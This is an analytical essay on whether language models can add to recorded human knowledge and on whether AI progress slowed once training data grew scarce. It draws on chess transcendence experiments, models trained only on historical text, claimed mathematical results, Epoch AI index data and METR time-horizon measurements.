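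Most of these transfer experiments provide the least evidence about the work that is hardest to check, because researchers need questions with answers they can mark to measure whether an ability has spread. Many jobs include both work that is easy to check and work that isn't. For example, a computer can confirm that the cases in a lawyer's brief exist and that the quotations are accurate, so a model can practise this thousands of times a day. It is harder to judge whether the client should have settled, because the litigation may take years and nobody learns what would have happened otherwise.

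## Tests of whether models go beyond what people have recorded

Most of the experiments on reinforcement learning used problems whose answers people already knew, because researchers had to mark the results. They therefore provide little evidence of whether a model can add to the stock of recorded knowledge. If models only redistribute what people have recorded, AI adds nothing to that stock, and progress must eventually slow to the human pace. A single correct and useful result that nobody had recorded would refute the strictest form of the claim that models only redistribute, so its defenders try to specify which kinds of result models cannot produce.

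### Arguments for a ceiling

Casado used the phrase "distribution in, distribution out" to mean that a model's results stay within the range of its data, so that the model does roughly what the average person of the last 3,000 years would have done. He told Labenz that models can still produce new text by averaging over many examples and by revising probabilities in response to a prompt. But he had seen no evidence, apart from perhaps some glimmers, that machines could form concepts from the world as people do.

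The podcaster Liron Shapira, in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, objected that Casado gave no way to tell whether an answer lies inside the distribution. A long paragraph is almost always new if it only has to differ from everything written before, but almost never if it also has to be unlike English. Without a standard between these extremes, a critic can respond to each success by widening the definition of the distribution. Shapira therefore asked Casado to name something that GPT-5 would be unable to do. But it is also unclear whether Shapira's own counterexample was new. GPT-4 had suggested a "Harmonic Growth Tree" to describe how harmonies branch in a piece of music, and Shapira could not find the phrase on Google. Fred Lerdahl and Ray Jackendoff had published tree diagrams of musical structure in 1983, however, so the model may have given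 a new name to an old idea.

Misra's claim is easier to test. According to Misra (2025), in *Language models*, a model trained on physics from before 1915 would never derive Einstein's relativity, even with unlimited computation, because it could not reject absolute time and propose spacetime. But physics texts from before 1915 already contain both ideas, since Einstein gave up absolute time in special relativity in 1905 and Hermann Minkowski combined space and time in 1908. A fair test would either stop the training data before 1905 or ask the model for general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

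Misra bases the claim on his finding that transformers revise probabilities almost exactly as a perfect reasoner would. Such a reasoner can only choose among hypotheses it can represent. His experiments used small models and problems with a known set of hypotheses, so they don't show which hypotheses a large model can represent after training on a library of physics.

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind gives a more detailed reason to expect a ceiling. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. If all the beans in the bag are white, one can deduce that any handful from it is white. If several handfuls from the bag are white, one can infer by induction that all the beans in it are. If someone finds white beans on a table next to a bag of white beans, the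 guess that they came from the bag is abduction. Zahavy extends the term to inventing a new rule that would explain a surprising observation. He thinks language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but structurally unable to perform this kind of abduction.

Zahavy's main example is general relativity. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on, as Newton's theory assumed. The one known anomaly was a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and might have added Vulcan to Newton's theory instead of replacing the theory. Einstein imagined that a person in a sealed box accelerating through space would see dropped objects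 fall just as they do on Earth, and he concluded that acceleration and gravity were locally the same thing. Zahavy attributes this step to the physical experience of falling and being pushed, which a language model has never had.

He also concedes that a current model could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions, and that it might notice for itself that a constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. This weakens the argument from Newton's accuracy, because a model could look for contradictions between theories even when their predictions are good. Much of what Einstein used was also already in print, including the measurements of falling bodies and Ernst Mach's criticism of absolute space. The history of how Einstein reached his premises can't rule out other routes to them.

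Zahavy treats the ARC-AGI puzzles as tests of abduction, because the solver must guess a hidden rule from two to five examples. ARC Prize, which runs them, has verified that a 2026 model scored 98 per cent on the original version. He would answer that the puzzles test abduction without the physical imagination that Einstein used. He proposes letting systems act inside simulated worlds that obey consistent physics. If this works, the ceiling applies to learning from text but not to learning in simulated worlds, which become another source of structure, contrary to premise 4.

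Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar position by a different argument. In *Foom & Doom* (2025) he argues that language models owe their abilities mainly to imitating people. Human societies built up language, science and industry over thousands of years with nobody else's writings to copy. A model that imitates scientists has the results of that process but may not be able to continue it for long by itself. This would explain why models do best where human examples are plentiful. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI, closer to the human brain, to be able to build up knowledge as human societies did, so his argument also predicts a limit for language models and not for AI as a whole.

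### Why prediction can exceed its sources

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, argued against the idea that a model trained on human text can be only as capable as the people who wrote it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he imagined a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers and then the primes, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The writer of the page chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and must find its factors to predict what comes next. For numbers with hundreds of digits, a computer could do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but no known method would let an ordinary computer do the factoring in a reasonable time. Predicting the page therefore takes more ability than writing it. The experiment with hidden cells in a cellular automaton, described earlier, found a small case of this in practice.

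The example does not show that models acquire such abilities. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT will not predict the two factors successfully when they are large, and training can leave a model with a high loss on those tokens. Training pushes a model to become more capable than the writer only where some learnable method would lower the loss.

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, a writer called janus made the broader claim that what a model can learn from a collection of texts is limited by what the texts jointly imply about the world, not by their best author. *The Limit of Language Models* defends this claim. Log files, experimental records and scientific papers depend on how the world behaves as well as on how people write. A model that predicted all of them perfectly would have to capture the processes that produced them, and might draw conclusions that no single reader had been able to draw.

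People have made discoveries by combining facts that were already recorded. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that one group of medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and another reported that blood flows poorly in patients with Raynaud's disease, which makes fingers cold and numb. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other. Using only published facts, Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's, a hypothesis that had not been recorded before. A later clinical trial gave it some support.

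*The Limit of Language Models* also lists reasons for caution. People have never written down much of their practical knowledge. Several different worlds could have produced the same library, and a model cannot determine from text which one is real. A model may be unable to learn about things that left no trace in anything people recorded, which also follows from the data processing inequality. The essay considers the limit of perfect prediction, which developers cannot reach with a finite stock of data. It gives a good reason to reject the best human author as a ceiling, but it doesn't say how far above that author a real model would get.

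### A chess model stronger than its teachers

In chess, a model's skill can be compared directly with that of the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, first worked out when a pure imitator could become the stronger player. If a model learns perfectly from k players, the probability it gives to a move is the average of theirs:

model(move) = (1/k) × Σ player(move)

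Suppose there are two players and only two types of position, rook endings and bishop endings, which are equally common. Each position has 20 legal moves, one of which is best. One player always finds the best move in rook endings and guesses in bishop endings, while the other does the opposite. Each is therefore right 52.5 per cent of the time. In every position, the model gives the best move a probability of 52.5 per cent and each of the other 19 moves 2.5 per cent. The model is right as often as either player if it picks moves in proportion to these probabilities, and right every time if it always picks the most probable move.

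Developers control this choice with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks options in proportion to their probabilities, and close to 0 it nearly always picks the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model at temperature 1 cannot outperform the best player it learned from, because an average of the players' scores is never higher than the highest score. At a low temperature, the model in effect takes a majority vote, which removes mistakes that the players do not share.

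The researchers tested this by training 50-million-parameter models on games from Lichess, a free chess website. The models learned to predict the text of games without access to the board or the rules. For each model, the researchers removed all games with players above a certain rating from its training data, then had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

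| Highest rating in the training games | Model's rating at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 (about 1450 at another point in the paper) |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No clear gain over its sources |

A player rated 450 points above an opponent should win more than 90 per cent of the available points, so the model trained on the weakest players' games became much stronger than any of them. Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came in a few positions. Lowering it raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some, probably where an individual player might have blundered.

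The method failed at 1500, where Zhang and colleagues found less variety in players' moves than in the weaker group. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. A majority vote cannot remove a mistake that most players make. The same limit applies to Misra's thought experiment, because nearly every physicist in 1904 believed in absolute time, and a vote among them would have kept it. Zhang and colleagues write that their result gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts, and a rating of 1500 is far below that of the best human players.

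The result does count against Casado's view that a model does what the average person would do. The average of many people's choices can be a better guide than any one person's. Where people's errors differ, a model can produce correct answers that none of its sources would have given reliably.

### Models trained on old text

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Several groups have built models that could be used for such a test.

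The largest of these models is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, journals, patents and law reports (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's libraries, and repeated that text about 2.6 times during training (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is smaller but focuses more on physics. Its training included a later stage on physics texts and a stage of reinforcement learning for discovery. *GPT-1905* describes a sister model trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905, which include the early work of Max Planck and Hendrik Lorentz but not special relativity.

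Luo and colleagues compared three of these models on school science questions, where guessing would score about 25 per cent, and on historical events from before each model's cut-off date. A model counted as recalling an event only if it gave the right year and added something correct about the event.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens of old text | Easy science questions | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
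| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 36.7% | 5.6% |

Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a modern model with only 4 billion parameters, scored 77.4 per cent on the same children's science questions, while the old-text models get about half of them wrong. If one of these weaker models failed to discover relativity, that would be little evidence about what language models can do in principle.

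Part of the difficulty is that software had to transcribe the text from scanned pages, and its errors slow learning. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That is still a small fraction of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, and the amount of text written by 1930 is fixed.

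### Keeping later knowledge out

Conversely, a model might succeed because text from after its cut-off date leaked into its training data. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to remove documents containing later phrases, but it missed some. They published an answer in which talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

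Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes from the books they trained their model on, but the model still showed knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to periodicals that the library had catalogued under the year each series began, so a journal founded before 1913 could bring in issues from decades later.

Training a model to answer questions can also let in modern material, because developers usually rely on modern examples or modern models. Levine and colleagues used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias for the first examples, but had Anthropic's Claude judge talkie's later answers and converse with it. After this training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of web articles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every answer in their training examples to use only words from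 a historical passage or a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

Researchers often check for leaks by measuring how surprising descriptions of later events are to a model. Events after their cut-off dates are more surprising to both talkie and TypewriterLM, while a modern model shows no such rise. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model, shows that this is weak evidence, because later events can be surprising to a model that has read a little about them. It compares how surprising chronicle entries are for years after 1840 and for years up to 1820. The later entries were about 9 per cent more surprising to a GPT-2 model, even though its training collection included part of the test text.

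Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about the events directly. The models gave fully correct answers for at most 0.1 per cent of later events and partly correct ones for at most 0.9 per cent. But the models often fail to recall events that are certainly in their training data, so more text could have leaked than these rates suggest. A test of discovery also needs a much higher standard than a test of general history, because a few pages on relativity could spoil the experiment. If one token in 100,000 of talkie's training data came from later books, that would be 2.6 million tokens, enough for more than a dozen textbooks.

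The GPT-1900 project shows how much the exact dates of the training data matter. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard base model includes some data from after 1900, and describes a stricter version built without it. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, another version was trained further on physics texts from before 1905. Planck proposed in December 1900 that matter emits energy in fixed amounts, so if that version suggested this, it might just be repeating him.

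The examiner can also leak knowledge to the model. Asking a model what would follow if every observer measured the same speed of light gives it one of Einstein's two premises. By Zahavy's account, this leaves only the deduction, which he thinks a model could do. A convincing test would give the model the puzzles physicists faced at the time and leave it to work out which assumption to drop.

Levine and colleagues propose tests of invention, with cases such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but report no results. Luo and colleagues did not test scientific discovery either. The nearest published test is on programming. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few sample programs in Python, a language that appeared in 1991. The models then had 100 attempts at each new problem. They did far worse than modern models, though they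 improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to the samples. In the best example, given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

This goes beyond anything written before 1931, since Python did not exist, but not far beyond it, because ciphers and subtraction were familiar and the samples supplied the language. Misra's prediction remains open. A fair test would need much stronger models, and their developers would have to keep later physics out of a much larger collection of text.

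### Results nobody had before

Researchers can avoid the problem of hindsight by testing current models on questions that nobody has answered, but they then have to establish that the answer is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he had not known about. Finding them was useful, but it added nothing to what people had already recorded.

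AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in May 2025, is a clearer case. A language model proposes changes to a program, a computer runs and scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring program, but they did not supply the answer, which anyone can check with algebra. Zahavy replies that AlphaEvolve, unlike Einstein, works within a fixed framework and depends on a score to guide it. That seems right, but the procedure was new, which refutes the claim that a system built on a language model can only return what people put into it.

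The number of claimed results has since grown sharply. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The Next Web reported that they include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors.

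A Lean proof is strong evidence because it does not depend on trusting OpenAI or its model. The computer confirms that the conclusion follows, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and that nobody had proved it before. The manuscripts without Lean proofs need the slower review that human papers get. To judge how much the model contributed, one would also need to know who chose the problems, what hints it received and how many attempts failed. Still, even if only one manuscript in ten were correct and new, the model would have added more than 70 results to known mathematics.

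Biology is harder to judge. On 23 September 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true if Claude added something to what the group had told it. But unpublished findings in a prompt are human knowledge too, so the size of Claude's contribution depends on what the scientists already knew. Laboratory tests can confirm that an enzyme works as claimed, but not who discovered it. A record of the conversations, compared with the group's earlier notes, would be much better evidence of that than either side's summary.

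### Recombination, deduction and new concepts

Some kinds of novelty are harder to reach than others, though people who claim there is a ceiling often treat them all as equally difficult. Combining existing knowledge, as Swanson did and as the chess models did in a simpler way, requires no new evidence or ideas. There is good evidence that models can do this, although the chess experiment reached only a modest standard. However, combining sources cannot correct errors or fill gaps that they all share.

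Deduction goes further, since known axioms imply more theorems than anyone could write down. Examples include AlphaEvolve's procedure, the manuscripts with Lean proofs, and the openings that AlphaZero found from the rules of chess. If AI systems can keep producing such results, they add to the stock in mathematics and probably in software. This would be enough to keep those fields from returning to the human pace, even if no model had an idea like Einstein's. In other fields, a deduction is only as reliable as its premises, which somebody has to test against the world.

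There is much less evidence for new concepts, and the best of it comes from AlphaZero, which is not a language model. In a study first released as a 2023 preprint, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for chess ideas that did not appear in human games. They showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas, and all four got better at choosing AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. AlphaZero had therefore learned something that experts didn't know but could be taught, though in a game with fixed rules.

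No comparable result exists for relativity or anything like it. In mathematics, it is also hard to separate deduction from the invention of a concept, because a difficult proof may depend on a new definition. Évariste Galois introduced the idea of a group around 1830 to explain which equations have solutions of a certain kind, and other mathematicians took decades to see how many other uses it had. OpenAI's manuscripts could also contain an idea with uses that nobody has seen yet. The first sign would be other mathematicians using one of the model's definitions to prove their own theorems.

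## How progress has gone since exhaustion was forecast

By early 2025, Sutskever and Musk had said that developers were running out of new human data. If they were right, and the rest of the exhaustion argument holds, progress should have slowed visibly by the end of 2026.

### The slowdown reports of late 2024

At first, progress seemed to be slowing. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, partly because the supply of good text was dwindling. Bloomberg reported a few days later that Google's next Gemini model had fallen short of the company's hopes and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources.

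OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, judged it only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark. Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, wondered whether developers would now have to spend ten times as much for each small improvement. But six months earlier, people had been saying that nothing better than GPT-4 was coming, and they were wrong, because OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 then improved on it through reinforcement learning. He could not tell whether reinforcement learning was the first of many such advances or a trick that would work only once.

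### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks. It uses a statistical model to estimate each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
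| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

By this measure, GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points higher than the original GPT-4. That is a gain of nearly 6 points a year, the same pace Epoch AI found for the leading models of its type. It still disappointed because o1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers), had scored 5 points higher than GPT-4.5 ten weeks earlier.

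Epoch AI found that the best score among models released between December 2021 and December 2025 rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90 per cent interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, found that the best score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

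GPT-6 Astra came out two days after that analysis ended. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model lists its score as 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5's, a rise of about 16 points a year. The trend fitted to earlier reasoning models predicted about 165 for that date, with a 90 per cent interval from 162 to 171. Nearly two years after Sutskever's talk, the index showed no slowdown.

Short stretches of the record can mislead, though. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, and by 1 September the best score had risen by less than a point, although the trend implied a rise of about five. The index also barely rose from March 2023 to February 2024, just before the faster period began. Predictions of a plateau tend to follow disappointing releases. Soon after GPT-5 appeared, Brian Basgen suggested in *An AI Plateau?* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2025) that language models might be nearing their limits,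 and by the following June the best score was 12 points higher. But his reasons included the cost of electricity and the models' weak grasp of the physical and social world, which a benchmark index does not measure well.

### Time horizons and individual tests

AI models often master a test within a year or two of its publication, so long-term trends are hard to track. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoids this problem by timing skilled people on tasks that take them from a second to many hours. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

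*Time Horizon 1.1*, published by METR in January 2026, gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes, GPT-5 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 hours. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, according to the January figures. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, are closer to four months, still much shorter than the seven months METR found for 2019 to 2025.

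These figures are imprecise. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the upper end of the range was over 20 hours, and the model succeeded 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current task set has too few long tasks. The newest models' horizons therefore can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since the spring of 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that public models were still improving quickly at skills used in AI research, and that measuring them was getting harder.

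ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly models can improve on a new test. It consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. When the test launched in March 2026, ARC Prize reported a best score of 0.5 per cent among leading models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own methods of managing the model's context, so the result depends a good deal on the tools around the model.

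On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI corrected the problems between those dates because errors affected 42 per cent of the whole collection. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but the rise is too large for the corrections to explain most of it.

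### Why "exponential" depends on the measure

The index has risen in roughly equal steps, while the time horizon has doubled again and again. Both can describe the same progress. Suppose a model has a time horizon of h hours and attempts tasks that take a person t hours. A simple version of METR's curve gives its success rate as

success rate = h / (h + t)

which is one half when h equals t. The table applies this to a test made up entirely of 8-hour tasks, and assumes that each doubling of the horizon adds 5 points to the index.

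| Index | Time horizon | Score on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 135 | 1 hour | 11% |
| 140 | 2 hours | 20% |
| 145 | 4 hours | 33% |
| 150 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 155 | 16 hours | 67% |
| 160 | 32 hours | 80% |
| 165 | 64 hours | 89% |

If each row is half a year later than the one above, the index grows in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, and the test score follows an S-shaped curve. Casado's remark that every exponential turns out to be a sigmoid is true of nearly any test scored out of 100, but the ability behind the score can keep growing after the score levels off.

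The assumption of 5 points per doubling roughly fits at least one case. In Epoch AI's data, the horizon rose from 22 minutes for o1-preview to 91 minutes for o3, released seven months later. The horizon doubled about twice in that time, and the index rose by 11.5 points.

*General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ. The statistical model determines the size of a point, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be as large an improvement as one from 150 to 160. Whether progress appears to be accelerating or gradually slowing therefore depends partly on the scale. Whether it has stopped completely does not, because changing the scale cannot turn a flat line into a rising one. This makes the record better evidence against a plateau than for any particular rate of growth.

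### What produced the gains

Disclosures from developers of open models show that ability rose without more training text. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on slightly less text than Alibaba had used for Qwen3-235B a year earlier, yet V4-Pro scored 149.2 on the index, almost 10 points more than Qwen3-235B did at its release. The comparison is rough because the companies used different designs and may have differed in how well they chose text and how much of it they rewrote. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the amount of human text was limiting progress.

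OpenAI also seems to have made progress without a larger training run. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI argued that OpenAI gained more from reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it would have from more pretraining. It estimated that the new reasoning methods could achieve the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining computation. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI did not expect the reduction in computation to last, and thought GPT-6 would probably need more than GPT-4.5 did.

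The cleanest evidence for the effect of later training comes from models that share the same pretraining. DeepSeek built R1 from the base model of V3, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3 in Epoch AI's data. The "thinking" version of Alibaba's July 2025 Qwen3-235B scored 5.7 points higher than the ordinary version. Each gain equals about a year of progress at the old pace. The gains reflect both reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it encourages, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of training from that of extra computation at the time of use.

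OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computation on each answer, give some idea of how much the second of these can add. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points more than GPT-5.5. Three points equal two to three months of progress at the recent pace, though the error ranges overlap. Users also pay for the extra computation each time they ask a question, whereas a better-trained model keeps its improvement.

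Pretraining still contributes to AI progress. Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Part of its improvement may therefore have come from one unusually big increase in training computation, which Anthropic could not repeat every few months. Todd's other possible explanations include chance, better general skills at long tasks, and researchers' use of AI.

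Progress has also been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures. Progress sped up on the index, the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and a collection of mathematics tests. On these three, separate straight lines for reasoning and other models fitted best, with an initial jump followed by growth two to three times as fast. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs with only five attempts and no outside tools. However, this test had only about a year of earlier data, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect. Still, the measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, as one would expect if reinforcement learning with verifiers caused much of the speed-up.

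### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed examination of what drives progress at a leading company. METR spent 11 weeks on it, with access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the main result, which is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the index (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this. It attributed most of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, mainly as an assistant to human researchers.

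METR also found no evidence that Anthropic would face a significant bottleneck in data, computation or algorithms over the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence available on whether a leading company is running out of useful training material. However, METR was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

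The public index does not show a doubling of pace since October 2025. One reason is that METR's figure includes unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that released models alone could suggest steady progress apart from a single jump with Mythos. Anthropic was also catching up, as its best public score rose by 15.6 points between the end of September 2025 and June 2026, while the best score from any company rose by 12.5.

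In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires that progress be twice as fast as before and that AI plausibly be the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. If she is right, AI already contributes substantially to research, although it contributes to better AI models and not directly to the stock of human knowledge.

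### What the companies keep secret

Few people outside Anthropic can check these conclusions. METR saw figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning, data efficiency, and the computation used in each area, which might have made it possible to divide up the gains properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and help others go faster.

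Outsiders have little information for estimating how much computation goes into training a model. For xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI relied on a presentation slide that could mean reinforcement learning used either as much computation as pretraining or a tenth as much. For Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, Epoch AI could only assume that later training had added between 1 and 100 per cent to the computation used for the original model.

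Even exact figures for the computation used in each kind of training would not show how much ability it added. The contribution of paid data is the hardest to assess, because reinforcement learning uses the problems and tests that experts are paid to write. If a model learns to find errors in a company's accounts, the gain depends both on the tasks an accountant wrote and on the computation used to practise them. No leading developer has published a full-scale experiment that separates the two effects.

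### Signs of slowing and forecasts of it

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, disputes the idea that AI research is accelerating rapidly. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he interprets OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat. This is only his interpretation of tests from a single company, but it fits Epoch AI's warning that hard-to-check work may not have sped up. A model can improve rapidly at well-specified problems while a research team still depends on people to choose the question and notice when a result makes no sense.

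A Stanford panel of 12 experts, which reviews the state of AI every five years, also thinks scaling is near its limits. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports its November 2026 conclusions in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. The panel says that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years, but that new, high-quality data is now running short and computation for the strongest models costs too much. It expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Sutskever likewise considers data scarce and expects progress to continue by other means. The panel also finds that AI's economic effect does not yet show in national statistics or companies' returns, so progress measured by output per worker would look much smaller than the index suggests.

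Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has a more specific reason to expect slowing. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he estimated that developers had increased computation for reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started from almost nothing. Suppose pretraining costs 100 million dollars and reinforcement learning costs 100 dollars. A millionfold increase in spending on reinforcement learning raises the total from about 100 million to 200 million dollars. Another tenfold increase raises it to 1.1 billion. If the fast progress since 2024 depended on this cheap expansion, it should slow once further expansion becomes expensive. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027. His argument would be weaker if developers learned to get much more from the same computation,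 as they have done with pretraining.

Many forecasters also expect human-level AI to take a long time. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) found that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to discount the experts' short-term caution, but a weaker reason to doubt the 2050 forecast, since benchmark scores may keep rising while AI still cannot do some kinds of work.

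### What two years of results can decide

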